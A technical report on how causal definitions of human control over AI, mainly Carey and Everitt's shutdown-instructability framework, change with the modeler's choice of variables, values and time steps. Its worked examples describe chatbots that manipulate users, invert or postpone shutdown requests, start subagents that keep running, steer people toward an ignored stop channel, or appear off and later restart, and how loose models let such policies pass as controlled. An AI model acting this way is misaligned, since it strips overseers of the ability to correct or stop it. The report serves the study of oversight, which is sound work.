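# How causal definitions of human control depend on the choice of variables and the level of detail

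## Causal models and published definitions of human control

Human control of an AI system is people's ability to direct, correct and stop the system. Some proposed definitions of this ability are causal: a person controls a system if a change in the person's decision would change what the system does. Applying such a definition requires a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others. A control verdict is the result of applying the definition to that model.

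Many causal models can describe the same system. An engineer can model shutdown as a yes-or-no variable or as the time the system took to stop, and the operator as a single person or a chain of staff. These choices sometimes change the verdict on whether humans control the system. It therefore matters which features of a model the verdict depends on, and when a verdict from a rough model also holds for a detailed one.

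Official texts describe loss of control without using a model. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, whose definition of loss of control includes people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Code lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks, according to Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. People can have an ability without using it. A log in which a shutdown followed every request records only what happened when somebody asked, whereas the ability to shut a model down also depends on what would happen if somebody asked tomorrow, in other circumstances. Causal models are designed to answer such questions.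 Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, explicitly connects them to control, writing that calling a system controllable presumably means that the overseer's instructions have some causal effect on what the system does.

### Structural causal models and influence models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from other variables and from outside (exogenous) factors. The exogenous factors have a probability distribution. A context is one full setting of these factors, and the equations then determine the value of every variable. Modelers draw the model as a graph, with an edge from X to Y whenever X appears in the equation for Y. X is then called a parent of Y. The graphs below contain no cycles.

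An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all other equations unchanged. This differs from observing that X=x, and the difference matters for control. Suppose a machine switches itself off every evening, when the operator also presses an off button that is not connected to anything. Let it be evening with probability 1/2, and write H=0 for a press and S=0 for the machine being off. Every press coincides with a shutdown, so P(S=0 | H=0) = 1. But do(H=0) has no effect on the machine, which is off half the time regardless, so P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1/2. A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with another equation instead of a constant. This can represent an operator who starts to follow a different habit.

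*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) models systems that make choices with a variant called the structural causal influence model. It has structure, decision and utility variables. Structure and utility variables have equations, as before. A decision variable has only a list of the variables that the agent can observe when it decides. The agent's policy supplies the missing equation for each decision, as a function from observations to actions. Once the policy is fixed, the result is an ordinary structural causal model, and interventions work in the usual way. One influence model therefore yields a causal model for each policy, so any judgment about whether a human has control applies to a particular policy in a particular model.

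### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt restrict themselves to one human, one AI system and a single yes-or-no request. A shutdown problem, as they define it, is an influence model that contains a directed path D1 → H → D2 → S → U, possibly with further variables along the way and around it. D1 and D2 are decisions of the AI system, before and after the request. H is the human's request, with H=0 a request to shut down. S records whether the system, including any subagents it has created, has shut down (S=0) or not, and U is the human's utility, on a scale where 0 is neutral. (The name has a wider use as well. Thornley means by "the shutdown problem" the engineering task of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue goals competently.)

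Carey and Everitt separate the decision to obey, D2, from the shutdown itself, S, and this distinction matters later. An agent may decide to obey but fail to bring about shutdown because it earlier created subagents that keep running without it. The human may also shut the agent down directly, in which case H affects S whatever the agent decides.

Second, H, the human node, is a structure variable rather than a decision. The model specifies the human's behavior with an equation from the start, and that behavior can be of any kind, including sensible, careless, or open to influence from D1. The model does not assume that the human is rational. The human's competence is therefore part of the model, and Carey and Everitt accept the consequence that control is a joint property of an agent and a particular human. The formalism does not distinguish between a person and a group at H, though the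 verdict on control may depend on which one H represents.

Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time that a person spends talking to it. In Carey and Everitt's model the chatbot first decides whether to manipulate the person (M=1) or not (M=0), and after the person's request it decides whether to stop (O=0) or to run on (O=1). These two are the D1 and D2 of the general scheme. The equations are:

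- L is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2
- H = M xor L
- S = O
- U = S(2L − 1)

L stands for the person's latent values, with L=1 for someone who is better off with the conversation and L=0 for someone who is worse off. The "exclusive or" in the second line makes H equal to L when M=0 and to 1 − L when M=1, so the person asks for what suits them unless they are manipulated, in which case they ask for the opposite. The utility is 0 if the chatbot has shut down. If it runs, the utility is +1 when L=1 and −1 when L=0. The only outside factor is the coin toss that settles L, so there are two contexts.

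### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A policy is obedient if the system shuts down with certainty under an intervention that sets the request to "shut down":

P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1.

The do() is essential to this definition. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker property, obedience on distribution, which requires only that P(S≠0, H=0) = 0, meaning that the system never actually keeps running after the human asks it to stop. If the human never asks, every system has the weaker property, but a system has the stronger one only if it would have stopped had the human asked.

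Obedience to a human who gives the wrong instructions protects nobody, so the second definition concerns the human. Write pa(H) for the values of the parents of H, which represent what the human has to go on. The human is vigilant if

E[U | pa(H)] < E[U | do(S=0), pa(H)] implies H=0.

In words, the human requests shutdown whenever, given pa(H), continuing has lower expected utility than shutdown. A vigilant human may also request shutdown in other cases, or even always. Carey and Everitt introduce a variable C that is 0 when the human is vigilant and 1 otherwise, and a policy ensures vigilance if P(C=0) = 1. They calculate the expectation on the left for the agent's actual policy, including whatever the agent does after the human's actual request. If the system will stop anyway, the two sides are equal and the human need not request shutdown.

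There remains a loophole. An agent may make itself indispensable, so that stopping it would cost the human 10 while letting it run costs only 1. A vigilant human then has no reason to ask for shutdown, and an obedient agent never has to stop. Caution closes the loophole by requiring that shutting the system down have non-negative expected utility for the human:

E[U | do(S=0)] ≥ 0.

In the example the left side is −10, and the agent fails.

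Shutdown instructability combines obedience, ensured vigilance and caution. The combination is useful because every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, which Carey and Everitt define as E[U] ≥ 0. The proof splits the situations pa(H) into two groups. Where continuing is worse in expectation than stopping, vigilance gives H=0 and obedience then gives S=0, so the human gets exactly the utility of a shutdown. In every other situation, continuing is at least as good in expectation as stopping, so the human's expected utility is at least that of a shutdown. Averaging over all situations gives E[U] ≥ E[U | do(S=0)], and by caution the right side is at least 0.

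Carey and Everitt discuss two policies for the chatbot that illustrate the definitions. The respect-and-obey policy sets M=0 and O=H, and the manipulate-and-invert policy sets M=1 and O=1−H. Under the first, H=L and so S=L. The chatbot stops for the person who is worse off with it (utility 0) and runs for the person who is better off (utility 1), so E[U] = 1/2. Under the second, H = 1−L and the chatbot inverts H, so S = 1−(1−L) = L. Each person gets the same outcome as under the first policy, and E[U] is again 1/2.

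Under the intervention do(H=0) on the request, the first policy sets O=0 and the system shuts down in both contexts. The second policy sets O=1 and the system keeps running in both. The first policy therefore obeys with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, although the human's utility is the same in every context.

It helps to add the two mixed policies, which do not appear in Carey and Everitt's paper but follow from the same equations.

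| Policy | E[U] | Probability of S=0 under do(H=0) | Probability that the human is vigilant | E[U] under do(S=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey (M=0, O=H) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Manipulate and obey (M=1, O=H) | −1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Respect and invert (M=0, O=1−H) | −1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Manipulate and invert (M=1, O=1−H) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the respect-and-obey policy is shutdown instructable. Every policy satisfies caution in this model, because a chatbot that is off always yields 0. The vigilance condition is meant to rule out cases like the second row, where the chatbot does as the person asks but has talked the person with L=0 into asking for more, and that person loses 1. Surprisingly, the person in the last row strictly meets the definition of vigilant despite having been manipulated, because the chatbot never runs at a loss to anyone. The manipulate-and-invert policy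 therefore fails only on obedience, and if a modeler wrongly judged it obedient, the other two conditions would not rule it out.

### Non-obstruction

One may object that the person in the last row has nothing to complain of. The answer in Carey and Everitt is a further definition, which they take over from an informal proposal by Alex Turner. If the human is really in control, things should still go well after the human has had a change of mind. They represent a change of mind by two soft interventions, one that replaces the equation for U (new values) and one that replaces the equation for H (new behavior). A policy is non-obstructive with respect to a list of such changes if, after each change on the list,

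E[U] ≥ E[U | do(S=0)],

so that letting the system run stays at least as good as shutdown. Carey and Everitt call this inequality "weakly outperforming shutdown", and it is not strict. Carey prints it in the same form in his thesis, and it could hardly be otherwise. A chatbot that always shuts down has equal values on both sides. It is obedient, and the human facing it is vigilant, yet a strict inequality would class it as obstructive.

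That would contradict their main theorem, that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human is still vigilant in every context where they were vigilant before. For the "only if" half, they argue that obedience survives any such change because do(H=0) overrides the new equation for H just as it overrode the old one, and the earlier proof then applies again. For the "if" half, they construct, for any policy that lacks one of the two properties, a change in values that makes the lapse as harmful as one likes. The theorem does not involve caution, and an agent that has made itself indispensable can still be non-obstructive.

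The manipulate-and-invert chatbot is obstructive. Carey and Everitt consider a person who comes to want simply to be obeyed, and report an expected utility of −1 for this policy and 0 for shutdown. Their formula for the new utility is very compressed, but a utility of +1 when S=H and −1 when S≠H reproduces both figures. The policy always does the opposite of the request, which gives −1 in both contexts. Shutdown holds S at 0, which matches the request in one of the two contexts and gives an average of 0. The respect-and-obey policy scores 1 with the same person.

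These definitions concern behavior and its consequences, while others concern what the agent is inclined to attempt. Nayebi (2026), for instance, requires that an agent have no incentive to stop humans from pressing the button and none to press it itself. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that definitions based on intent are intuitively appealing, but prefer behavioral ones because they can be tested without access to the agent's internals. Carey and Everitt also cover only part of the official concern, since they formalise "shut down" but not "direct" or "modify". Uuk and colleagues set aside "explicit control", the following of direct orders, because a system that takes orders literally can behave unsafely. They instead define loss of control as the developers' inability to predict or steer what the system does. Requiring vigilance addresses part of this problem, since the human must then ask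 for shutdown when continuing to run would be worse, but it demands a lot of the human.

### What a modeler can change

All of these formulas mention variables by name, and someone had to choose the variables. Four kinds of change are open to a modeler.

1. Adding a variable or dropping one.
2. Merging several variables into one.
3. Merging several values of a variable into one value.
4. Adding an edge or dropping one.

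Dropping O from the chatbot model changes no entry in the table. O is redundant because S=O, so a modeler can instead write S=H for the obedient policies and S=1−H for the inverting ones. Dropping M, H and O together, however, leaves only L, S and U, with S=L under both of Carey and Everitt's policies. The obedient and disobedient chatbots then have the same model, which predicts the human's utility perfectly but contains no human node to intervene on.

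The choice of edges can matter as much as the choice of variables. If we drop the edge from M to H in the model of the manipulate-and-obey policy, then H=L whatever the chatbot does. As a result, S=L, the expected utility rises from −1/2 to 1/2, the human is vigilant with probability 1, and the policy becomes shutdown instructable. The model without the edge is false of a chatbot that can manipulate people, but it is more troublesome when both models are defensible and the verdict still changes.

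Carey and Everitt make changes of this sort. Their general diagram of the shutdown problem is a latent projection, a graph that shows D1, H, D2, S and U but not the remaining variables. They also suggest treating a long interaction as a series of one-step shutdown problems, in each of which D1 stands for all of the agent's earlier decisions. This merges variables, and they give no result on whether the verdicts stay the same afterward. In his thesis, Carey discusses a related difficulty, which is that his graphical tests for an agent's incentives require someone to know the causal structure. He writes that experts sometimes know it and sometimes know too little, and that some situations fit no fixed graph and are easier to describe with a probability tree. Choosing the variables is a separate problem, because even a modeler who knew the system completely would have to decide how much of it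 to include.

Comparing two models of the same system requires a way to match their states. A coarsening map, written τ, is a function that sends each state of the more detailed model (the fine model) to a state of the less detailed one (the coarse model). For example, when the modeler drops O from the chatbot model, τ takes a list of values for M, L, H, O, S and U and deletes the value of O. The theory of τ-abstraction addresses the further question of whether interventions in the two models also match.

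No published study seems to have applied a definition of human control to both a fine and a coarse model of the same system and compared the results, though one may exist under another name. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) is the closest. Its notion of shutdown is weaker than Carey and Everitt's because it allows an agent to resist for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, as long as the agent shuts down later. The paper examines when good behavior in one setting extends to a new one, whereas this report keeps the agent's circumstances fixed and changes only how they are described. The cases in the following sections build on Carey and Everitt's shutdown model, but the cases and their numbers were invented for this report.

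## What counts as shut down, and how soon

All three conditions for shutdown instructability include the outcome variable S, which is coarse. In Carey and Everitt's definition, S covers the system and its subagents, so a single yes or no describes what may be many programs on many machines. A modeler who does not know about a subagent, or who regards it as a separate product, will define S more narrowly. S also depends on when somebody checks whether the system has stopped, although the equations do not show that time.

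### A chatbot with a subagent

Suppose that the chatbot, before the person makes any request, starts a second program that sends the person messages and does not respond to requests. (Carey and Everitt mention a similar trick, a chatbot that opens a new chat window to continue the conversation.) Let S1 be 1 if the main process is running and S2 be 1 if the subagent is running. The chatbot does not manipulate the person, and its main process follows the request. The messages cost every person 1, whatever their values. The equations are:

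- L is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2
- H = L
- S1 = H
- S2 = 1
- U = S1(2L − 1) − S2

The person with L=1 gains 1 from the conversation and loses 1 to the messages, for a total of 0. The person with L=0 stops the conversation and still loses 1. The expected utility is −1/2.

If S1 is the outcome variable, the policy is obedient, because the main process stops in both contexts under do(H=0). The human is vigilant, because the only person who would gain nothing from the main process has already stopped it. But the policy is not cautious, because do(S1=0) leaves the subagent running and gives a utility of −1 in both contexts.

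Now let the outcome variable be S, with S=1 if S1 or S2 is 1. Under do(H=0) the subagent keeps running, so S=1 in both contexts and the policy obeys with probability 0. But the policy is cautious, since S can be 0 only if both programs are off, so do(S=0) switches both off and gives a utility of 0. (Setting S to 1 would be ambiguous, because three combinations of S1 and S2 give S=1 and have different effects, but none of the conditions uses this intervention.) The person with L=0 would now be better off with a complete shutdown and requests one, so the human is still vigilant.

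Whether the policy is obedient or cautious depends on the model, but it is not shutdown instructable in either. Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial, and their proof holds whatever outcome variable S stands for, as long as U is right. Since E[U] is −1/2 here, the policy is not beneficial, so no choice of outcome variable could make it shutdown instructable.

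The protection disappears if the modeler also gets U wrong, which is very likely if they have overlooked the subagent. Without the term for S2, the utility is U = S1(2L − 1). The S1 model is then identical to the model of the respect-and-obey chatbot, with an expected utility of 1/2. Under this model, the system counts as being under human control even though it includes a program the human cannot stop.

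| Outcome variable | Utility U | E[U] | Probability of shutdown under do(H=0) | Human vigilant | E[U] if the outcome variable is set to 0 | Shutdown instructable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | S1(2L − 1) − S2 | −1/2 | 1 | yes | −1 | no |
| S1 or S2 | S1(2L − 1) − S2 | −1/2 | 0 | yes | 0 | no |
| S1 | S1(2L − 1) | 1/2 | 1 | yes | 0 | yes |
| S1 or S2 | S1(2L − 1) | 1/2 | 0 | yes | 0 | no |

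Accuracy alone does not settle which variable the definition should name. The modeler in the third row arguably should have counted the messages' effect on the person's utility, but the results can differ even without that mistake. Suppose that the subagent only keeps an archive of the conversation, and that the person does not mind. Then S1(2L − 1) is the person's true utility, and the last two rows both describe the system without error. S1 records whether the main process is running, and S records whether anything is running. Yet the policy is shutdown instructable in the model that uses S1 and disobeys with certainty in the model that uses S.

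A stricter test of accuracy does not settle the choice of model either. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) prove that a modeler can drop a variable that affects no other variable without changing any predicted effect among those that remain. The harmless archive is such a variable, so the S1 model in the third row is exactly consistent with the full one. They prove the same for variables on which nobody intervenes. The modeler can therefore also drop the harmful subagent, keeping its cost as a constant by writing U = S1(2L − 1) − 1, as long as switching the subagent off is not one of the interventions of interest. They give no criterion for choosing among several exact simplifications of a model.

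Non-obstruction gives a reason to prefer the wider variable. Suppose the person comes to object to the archive, so that it now lowers their utility by 1. Their utility is then the one in the first two rows. With S1 as the outcome, letting the system run gives −1/2 and shutdown gives −1, so the policy is non-obstructive under this change. With S as the outcome, letting it run still gives −1/2 but shutdown gives 0, so the policy is obstructive. The comparison using S is surely the relevant one for somebody who wants the archive switched off, because the one using S1 compares running the main process with stopping it, and the archive remains in either case.

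The choice also affects what a system learns to do if a developer trains it to satisfy the definition. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that selects the highest-reward policy among those that satisfy the three conditions. Suppose the chatbot's reward is S1 + S2, the total time its programs spend running, and the chatbot can choose whether to start the subagent. Under the model in the third row, the best permitted policy starts the subagent and has an expected reward of 3/2. Under the other three models, no permitted policy starts it, and the best has an expected reward of 1/2. With the third-row model, the algorithm would therefore select a policy that exploits the gap in the definition, and the human would still count as being in control.

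### Defining shutdown for systems that delegate

The distinction between S1 and S appears, without those names, in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). The paper says that a utility function that rewards shutdown must take account of both the agent's last action, for example whether the original hardware shuts down, and its earlier actions, such as building a successor that nobody can shut down. The paper then examines an agent whose designers compensate it for whatever it loses by being off, a technique known as utility indifference. It proves that this agent shuts down when it observes that someone has pressed the button. It also proves that if the agent writes the software for heavy machinery, it will not give up any utility to make the machinery respond to the same button. In the terms used above, S1 goes to 0 and S does not.

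Soares and colleagues also describe problems with the widest possible definition of shutdown. An agent that is constructing a building could stop all its machines at once on receiving the signal, which might endanger people nearby. It could instead take down everything it has begun to build, but then parts of it would have to keep running for hours or days. They regard specifying safe shutdown as a difficult problem in its own right, and assume it is solved only so that they can study incentives. They also think that requiring the agent to preserve its shutdown behavior "at all costs" does not help, because the agent might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

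Carey and Everitt agree that the question has received little attention. Pulling the plug is enough for a simple system, they write, but it may be dangerous for one that runs an electricity network, and useless for one that has passed its work on to other agents. Ideally, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user, but these two aims can conflict. Suppose S2 in the last row of the table is a program that keeps the power grid stable while engineers take over. A responsible handover then counts as disobedience under the wider model but not under the narrower one. So for the same two rows, the wide variable works better when S2 is an unwanted archive, and the narrow one works better when S2 is a handover program. A definition that handled both cases would have to distinguish among the things a system leaves running, for instance by whether the human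 can stop each one separately.

Later work mostly leaves the matter to the modeler. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, shutdown means reaching one of a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave, and the modeler chooses the set. The paper suggests that the set could contain only states in which the agent has shut down without creating any remote subagents, but adds that subagent creation may be hard to quantify in practice. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks for agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances, since the desirable shutdown behavior may vary with the circumstances. That would allow one rule for the power grid and another for the chatbot. However, he explicitly sets aside the requirement that Soares and colleagues use to cover subagents, which is that a system preserve people's ability to shut it down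 as it evolves.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) points out that stopping an agent may not stop work it has delegated, scheduled or launched. To include all such work in S, a modeler must know which programs exist and which influence one another. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, reported that supposedly isolated agents had in fact communicated, so a causal graph that treated them as isolated would have been missing an edge.

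Current tests of language models use a much narrower outcome than either S or S1. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts a shutdown request into a recorded session in which an agent works on a programming task, then records the tested model's reply. The model can agree to stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a signature that proves who sent the request. In 63,000 such tests on seven models, the share of responses that did not comply was 0.8% and 3.6% on two sets of benchmark tasks and 1.4% on recorded conversations with developers. On the benchmark tasks, the test does not execute the agent's commands, so there is no running process to stop. In Carey and Everitt's scheme this measures D2, the decision to obey, and a model that always agrees to stop could still leave subagents running in a real deployment. The low rates are therefore encouraging about D2, but they do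 not establish obedience in the sense of S.

### Thirty seconds

Suppose next that there are no subagents and that the system always stops exactly 30 seconds after a request. One modeler uses one-minute steps and lets S be the state of the system one step after the request. The system is off by then, so P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1 and the system is fully obedient. Another modeler uses the same definition with one-second steps. The system is still running one second after the request, so the probability is 0 and the system is fully disobedient.

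Both models are right about when the system stops. The verdicts differ because both definitions use the phrase "one step later", and a step is 60 seconds long in one model and 1 second long in the other. Adding a deadline to the definition fixes this, so that a system is obedient if it is off with probability 1 a stated number of seconds after do(H=0). The system is then obedient in the one-second model for every deadline of 30 seconds or more, and in the one-minute model for every such deadline where that model has enough detail to determine the verdict. It does not have enough detail for a deadline of 45 seconds, because it records only that the system was running at the request and off a minute later, which is true both of a system that takes 40 seconds to stop and of one that takes 50.

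A deadline still doesn't account for harm done before it. Suppose the person with L=0 loses 1/60 for every second that the system runs after the request. If the system stops after 30 seconds, they have lost 1/2, but a one-minute model with the equation U = S(2L − 1) gives a loss of 0 because S is 0 at the end of the minute. Half a minute hardly matters for most chatbots, but a program that trades shares or controls machinery can do a lot of harm in that time, so its deadline should depend on how fast the harm accumulates.

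Carey and Everitt say little about time. They call a one-step problem a snapshot of a longer sequence, but whether a system is obedient in a snapshot still depends on the length of the step. In the one-second model, it is obedient only if a request made in that second leads to shutdown in the next. The 30-second system never meets this condition, so it is disobedient in every snapshot even though it always stops. Any delay has this effect if the steps are short enough, so in a sufficiently detailed model, no physical system can satisfy a definition that requires obedience at every moment.

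Other authors measure time in ways that are hard to compare. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* suggests that safe states could be those in which the agent has shut down within 5 minutes of deployment, rather than within 5 minutes of a request. One of its main results concerns the expected number of steps until shutdown. Suppose this number is below N for every policy within some margin of optimal. Then in a sufficiently similar environment it is below N+1 for every policy within half that margin, with one exception discussed below. This result is less reassuring if a step lasts a day than if it lasts a second.

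Biyani and colleagues specify the moment of the request by its relative position in the recorded conversation rather than by elapsed time, and they count any postponement, however short, as non-compliance. This merges the values "later" and "never". In one test, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine and then postponed, explaining that the fix was complete but not yet submitted. Among the non-compliant responses in developer conversations to which the study assigned a reason, 18.5% agreed to stop without asking for a delay, yet selected the option to postpone. A scoring rule that allowed a one-minute delay might well have counted some of these as compliant, which would have lowered the reported non-compliance rate of 1.4% without any change in the models.

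### Models of where a process ends up

A modeler can also leave time out and describe only a process's equilibrium, the state in which it settles. Rubenstein and colleagues show when this is legitimate for processes in which the variables at each step are a linear function of their values at the previous step, plus outside factors that stay constant over time. The linear function must be a contraction, meaning that it shrinks distances, so that the process converges. The coarsening map τ sends each complete history to its limit. Under these assumptions, there is a structural causal model of the limits that correctly predicts the effect of every intervention that holds a variable at a fixed value for all time.

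For shutdown, let the system have a level of activity A between 0 and 1, and let the request affect it gradually:

A at the next step = a × (A now) + (1 − a) × (H now),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how sluggish the system is. If H stays constant, A converges to a value that satisfies A = aA + (1 − a)H. Subtracting aA from both sides and dividing by 1 − a gives A = H. The equilibrium model is therefore A = H for every value of a. Under do(H=0) the activity settles at 0, and the model certifies obedience.

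If a fully active system starts at A = 1 and H is held at 0 from then on, its activity after t steps is a to the power t. With a = 1/2, activity falls below 0.01 after 7 steps. With a = 0.999, it takes 4,603 steps, or about 77 minutes if each step lasts a second. The equilibrium model is the same for both systems, so it leaves out how soon each one stops. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013), which derives causal models from the equilibria of differential equations, notes more generally that different dynamics can yield identical structural causal models. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, calls such models compressed representations of a process in time and stresses that real actions take time to produce their effects.

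The requirement that interventions last for all time also matters. Someone who presses a button and lets go sets H to 0 for a single step. With a = 1/2, the activity drops from 1 to 1/2, then climbs back to 3/4 and 7/8 once H returns to 1. The equilibrium model has no intervention that corresponds to such a press. The conclusion that the system is obedient applies to a switch that stays off, and a modeler who applies it to a push button will be wrong.

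*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) shows that for some dynamical systems, no structural causal model fully captures how the system's stationary behavior responds to interventions. It introduces a more general kind of model, the causal constraints model, and proves that this always suffices if the system has a unique equilibrium of a suitable form under every intervention. But a causal constraints model of the equilibrium describes where the system ends up, not how long it takes to get there.

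Finally, a system can be off at the deadline and turn back on later. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* treats this case as an exception and calls it "playing dead", where the agent enters a state that closely resembles a safe state but from which it can escape. Suppose an agent switches off immediately on request, then has a 1% chance of restarting at each later step. One step after the request, it is certain to be off and counts as obedient. The probability that it stays off for the next 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A modeler who uses S=0 for both "off for now" and "off for good" cannot distinguish this agent from one that stays off, so the definition needs to specify how long the system must remain off as well as how soon it must stop.

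## Two ways of asking for shutdown treated as one

Modelers can merge values of the human node H as easily as values of S. The single value H=0 stands for every way of asking for shutdown, but a system may respond to one way and ignore another.

### A button that works and a microphone that does not

Suppose that the chatbot has a stop button and also accepts speech. Pressing the button stops it, while saying "stop" has no effect. Let R record what the person does, with the values "button", "speech" and "none". The person with L=0 is still worse off with the conversation and always asks for it to end. The equations are:

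- L is 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2
- R = "none" if L=1; if L=0, R is "button" with probability q and "speech" with probability 1 − q
- S = 0 if R = "button", and S = 1 otherwise
- U = S(2L − 1)

In this fine model, the chatbot shuts down with probability 1 under do(R="button") and with probability 0 under do(R="speech"). A coarse model that uses H in place of R needs a coarsening map, which sends "button" and "speech" to H=0 and "none" to H=1. The intervention do(H=0) can then stand for either R="button" or R="speech", which are its realisations in the fine model. Because these have different effects, do(H=0) is an ambiguous intervention.

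A modeler who wants a single number has to decide how much weight each realisation gets. If people who ask use the button 90% of the time, weighting by their habits gives

P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

A modeler who knows nothing about these habits might give the two ways of asking equal weight and get 0.5. A modeler who assumes the worst case gets 0, because the person might speak. The chatbot is the same in all three calculations.

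The other two conditions for shutdown instructability do not help choose among these numbers. Everyone with L=0 makes a request, so the human is vigilant, and a chatbot that is off yields 0 utility, so the policy is cautious. The theorem that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial does not rule out any of the answers either, because the expected utility is q/2, which is positive (0.45 when q is 0.9).

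The modeler could also count only a press of the button as a request. The chatbot is then fully obedient, but the human is vigilant only with probability 0.95, because with probability 0.05 the person has L=0 and speaks, which no longer counts as a request. The policy still isn't shutdown instructable, but the failure is now the person's instead of the chatbot's. A developer who reads the first model will connect the microphone, while one who reads the second may just tell people to use the button.

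### Steering people toward speech

The chatbot can change q. Let M=1 now mean that it moves the button into a submenu and displays the words "Just tell me when you want to stop". Suppose this lowers q, the share of requests made with the button, from 0.9 to 0.2. The probability of shutdown under do(H=0), weighted by habits, then also falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the person's expected utility falls from 0.45 to 0.1. The equation for S does not change, since the chatbot still stops for every press and ignores every spoken request.

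A chatbot trained to maximise conversation time would benefit from this steering, because the probability that it keeps running, 1 − q/2, rises from 0.55 to 0.9. If H=0 covers both kinds of request, the steering does not affect vigilance, because the person with L=0 still asks for shutdown. If only a press counts as H=0, the probability that the human is vigilant drops from 0.95 to 0.6.

Steering people towards the button is also a problem, at least for the definition. If everyone uses the button, q and the weighted average are both 1, so the chatbot counts as obedient although it still ignores speech. An average equals 1 exactly when every realisation with a positive weight is certain to lead to shutdown. A way of asking that nobody uses has no weight, so ignoring it doesn't lower the average. Weighting by habits therefore makes obedience depend on how people ask, even though the do() makes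 it independent of whether anybody actually asks.

### Total cholesterol and well-defined interventions

Total cholesterol, a familiar variable in medical research, has the same defect. It has two major components, LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL, which lowers it. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a trial in which diets keep one group's total high and another's at a medium level, and the medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. One cannot interpret this difference as the effect of total cholesterol, because a medium total can consist of low HDL and high LDL, or of medium amounts of both. The ambiguity would remain even in a trial without confounding or random error. Dong credits the point to Spirtes and Scheines (2004).

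*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives numbers for the example. In its model, LDL and HDL are each either high (1) or low (0). The probability of heart disease is 0.9 if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 0.1 in the other three cases. A total of 1 can therefore mean a risk of 0.9 or 0.1, and no equation that takes only the total as input can give both. The difference, LDL − HDL, works better because it merges only "both high" and "both low", and the risk is 0.1 in both cases.

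Researchers disagree about which variables allow well-defined interventions, and Dong describes three positions. Holland counts something as a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment, which Dong considers too restrictive because it excludes attributes such as mass. Hernán, Taubman and VanderWeele require that different ways of setting a variable to the same value lead to roughly the same distribution of outcomes. Pearl defines an effect by an ideal intervention that changes only the variable in question, so conflicting results from imperfect real interventions do not count against the variable.

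Dong replies that results can conflict for two reasons. Sometimes the experiment is flawed. A tester who presses the stop button and also knocks out the power cable will overestimate the button's effect, and a more careful test would fix this. In other cases, the variable combines things with different effects, so even ideal interventions on it are ambiguous. Asking for shutdown by button or by speech is such a case, because a tester could make both requests flawlessly and still get opposite results. Adjusting for confounders does not help either. When the ambiguity is too large, Dong recommends replacing the variable with its components, which here means replacing H with R.

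Dong adds that an intervention is well-defined only relative to an effect. If the chatbot keeps a log that records every request, whether pressed or spoken, do(H=0) has a definite effect on the log but not on S. The human node can therefore be adequate for auditing requests but not for making a claim about control.

### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim state a general rule for when a modeler may merge values, which they call the abstract invariance condition. Write τᵢ for the part of the coarsening map that gives the i-th coarse variable, and fᵢ for the fine-model equations of the variables that make it up. The condition is that whenever two fine states v and v′ satisfy τ(v) = τ(v′), then for every context u and every i,

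τᵢ(fᵢ(v, u)) = τᵢ(fᵢ(v′, u)).

A modeler may merge values only if they have the same downstream effects in every context, apart from differences that the coarse model ignores. "Button" and "speech" fail this condition because one gives S=0 and the other S=1. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a coarse model can match all the fine model's observational, interventional and counterfactual probabilities if and only if the condition holds for the fine model or for another model with the same probabilities.

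Equal probabilities of shutdown are not enough to satisfy the condition. Suppose the button and the microphone each work on half of all days, but never on the same day. Each request succeeds with probability 1/2, so the probability of shutdown under do(H=0) is 1/2 however the two requests are weighted. But on any day one works and the other does not, so the condition fails. The merged model also omits the useful fact that a person who tries both will always succeed. For full obedience, equal probabilities are enough, because two requests that each succeed with probability 1 have the same effect in every context, apart from contexts of probability zero.

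This chatbot keeps running whether someone says "stop" or says nothing, so the condition also allows a modeler to merge "speech" with "none", which few people would want. The chatbot then counts as fully obedient. If this were the only rule for choosing the values of H, almost any system could count as obedient, because the modeler could set H=0 for exactly those inputs that stop it. A chatbot that stops only when someone types a secret 40-character code would be obedient, though hardly anyone facing it would be vigilant. The modeler needs some other basis for deciding what counts as a request, such as what people mean by their words or what the developer has promised them.

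### Projected abstractions

Merged values often violate the condition, which is hard to check without the true fine model. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) therefore propose projected abstractions, which keep the coarse variable and treat the lost detail as chance.

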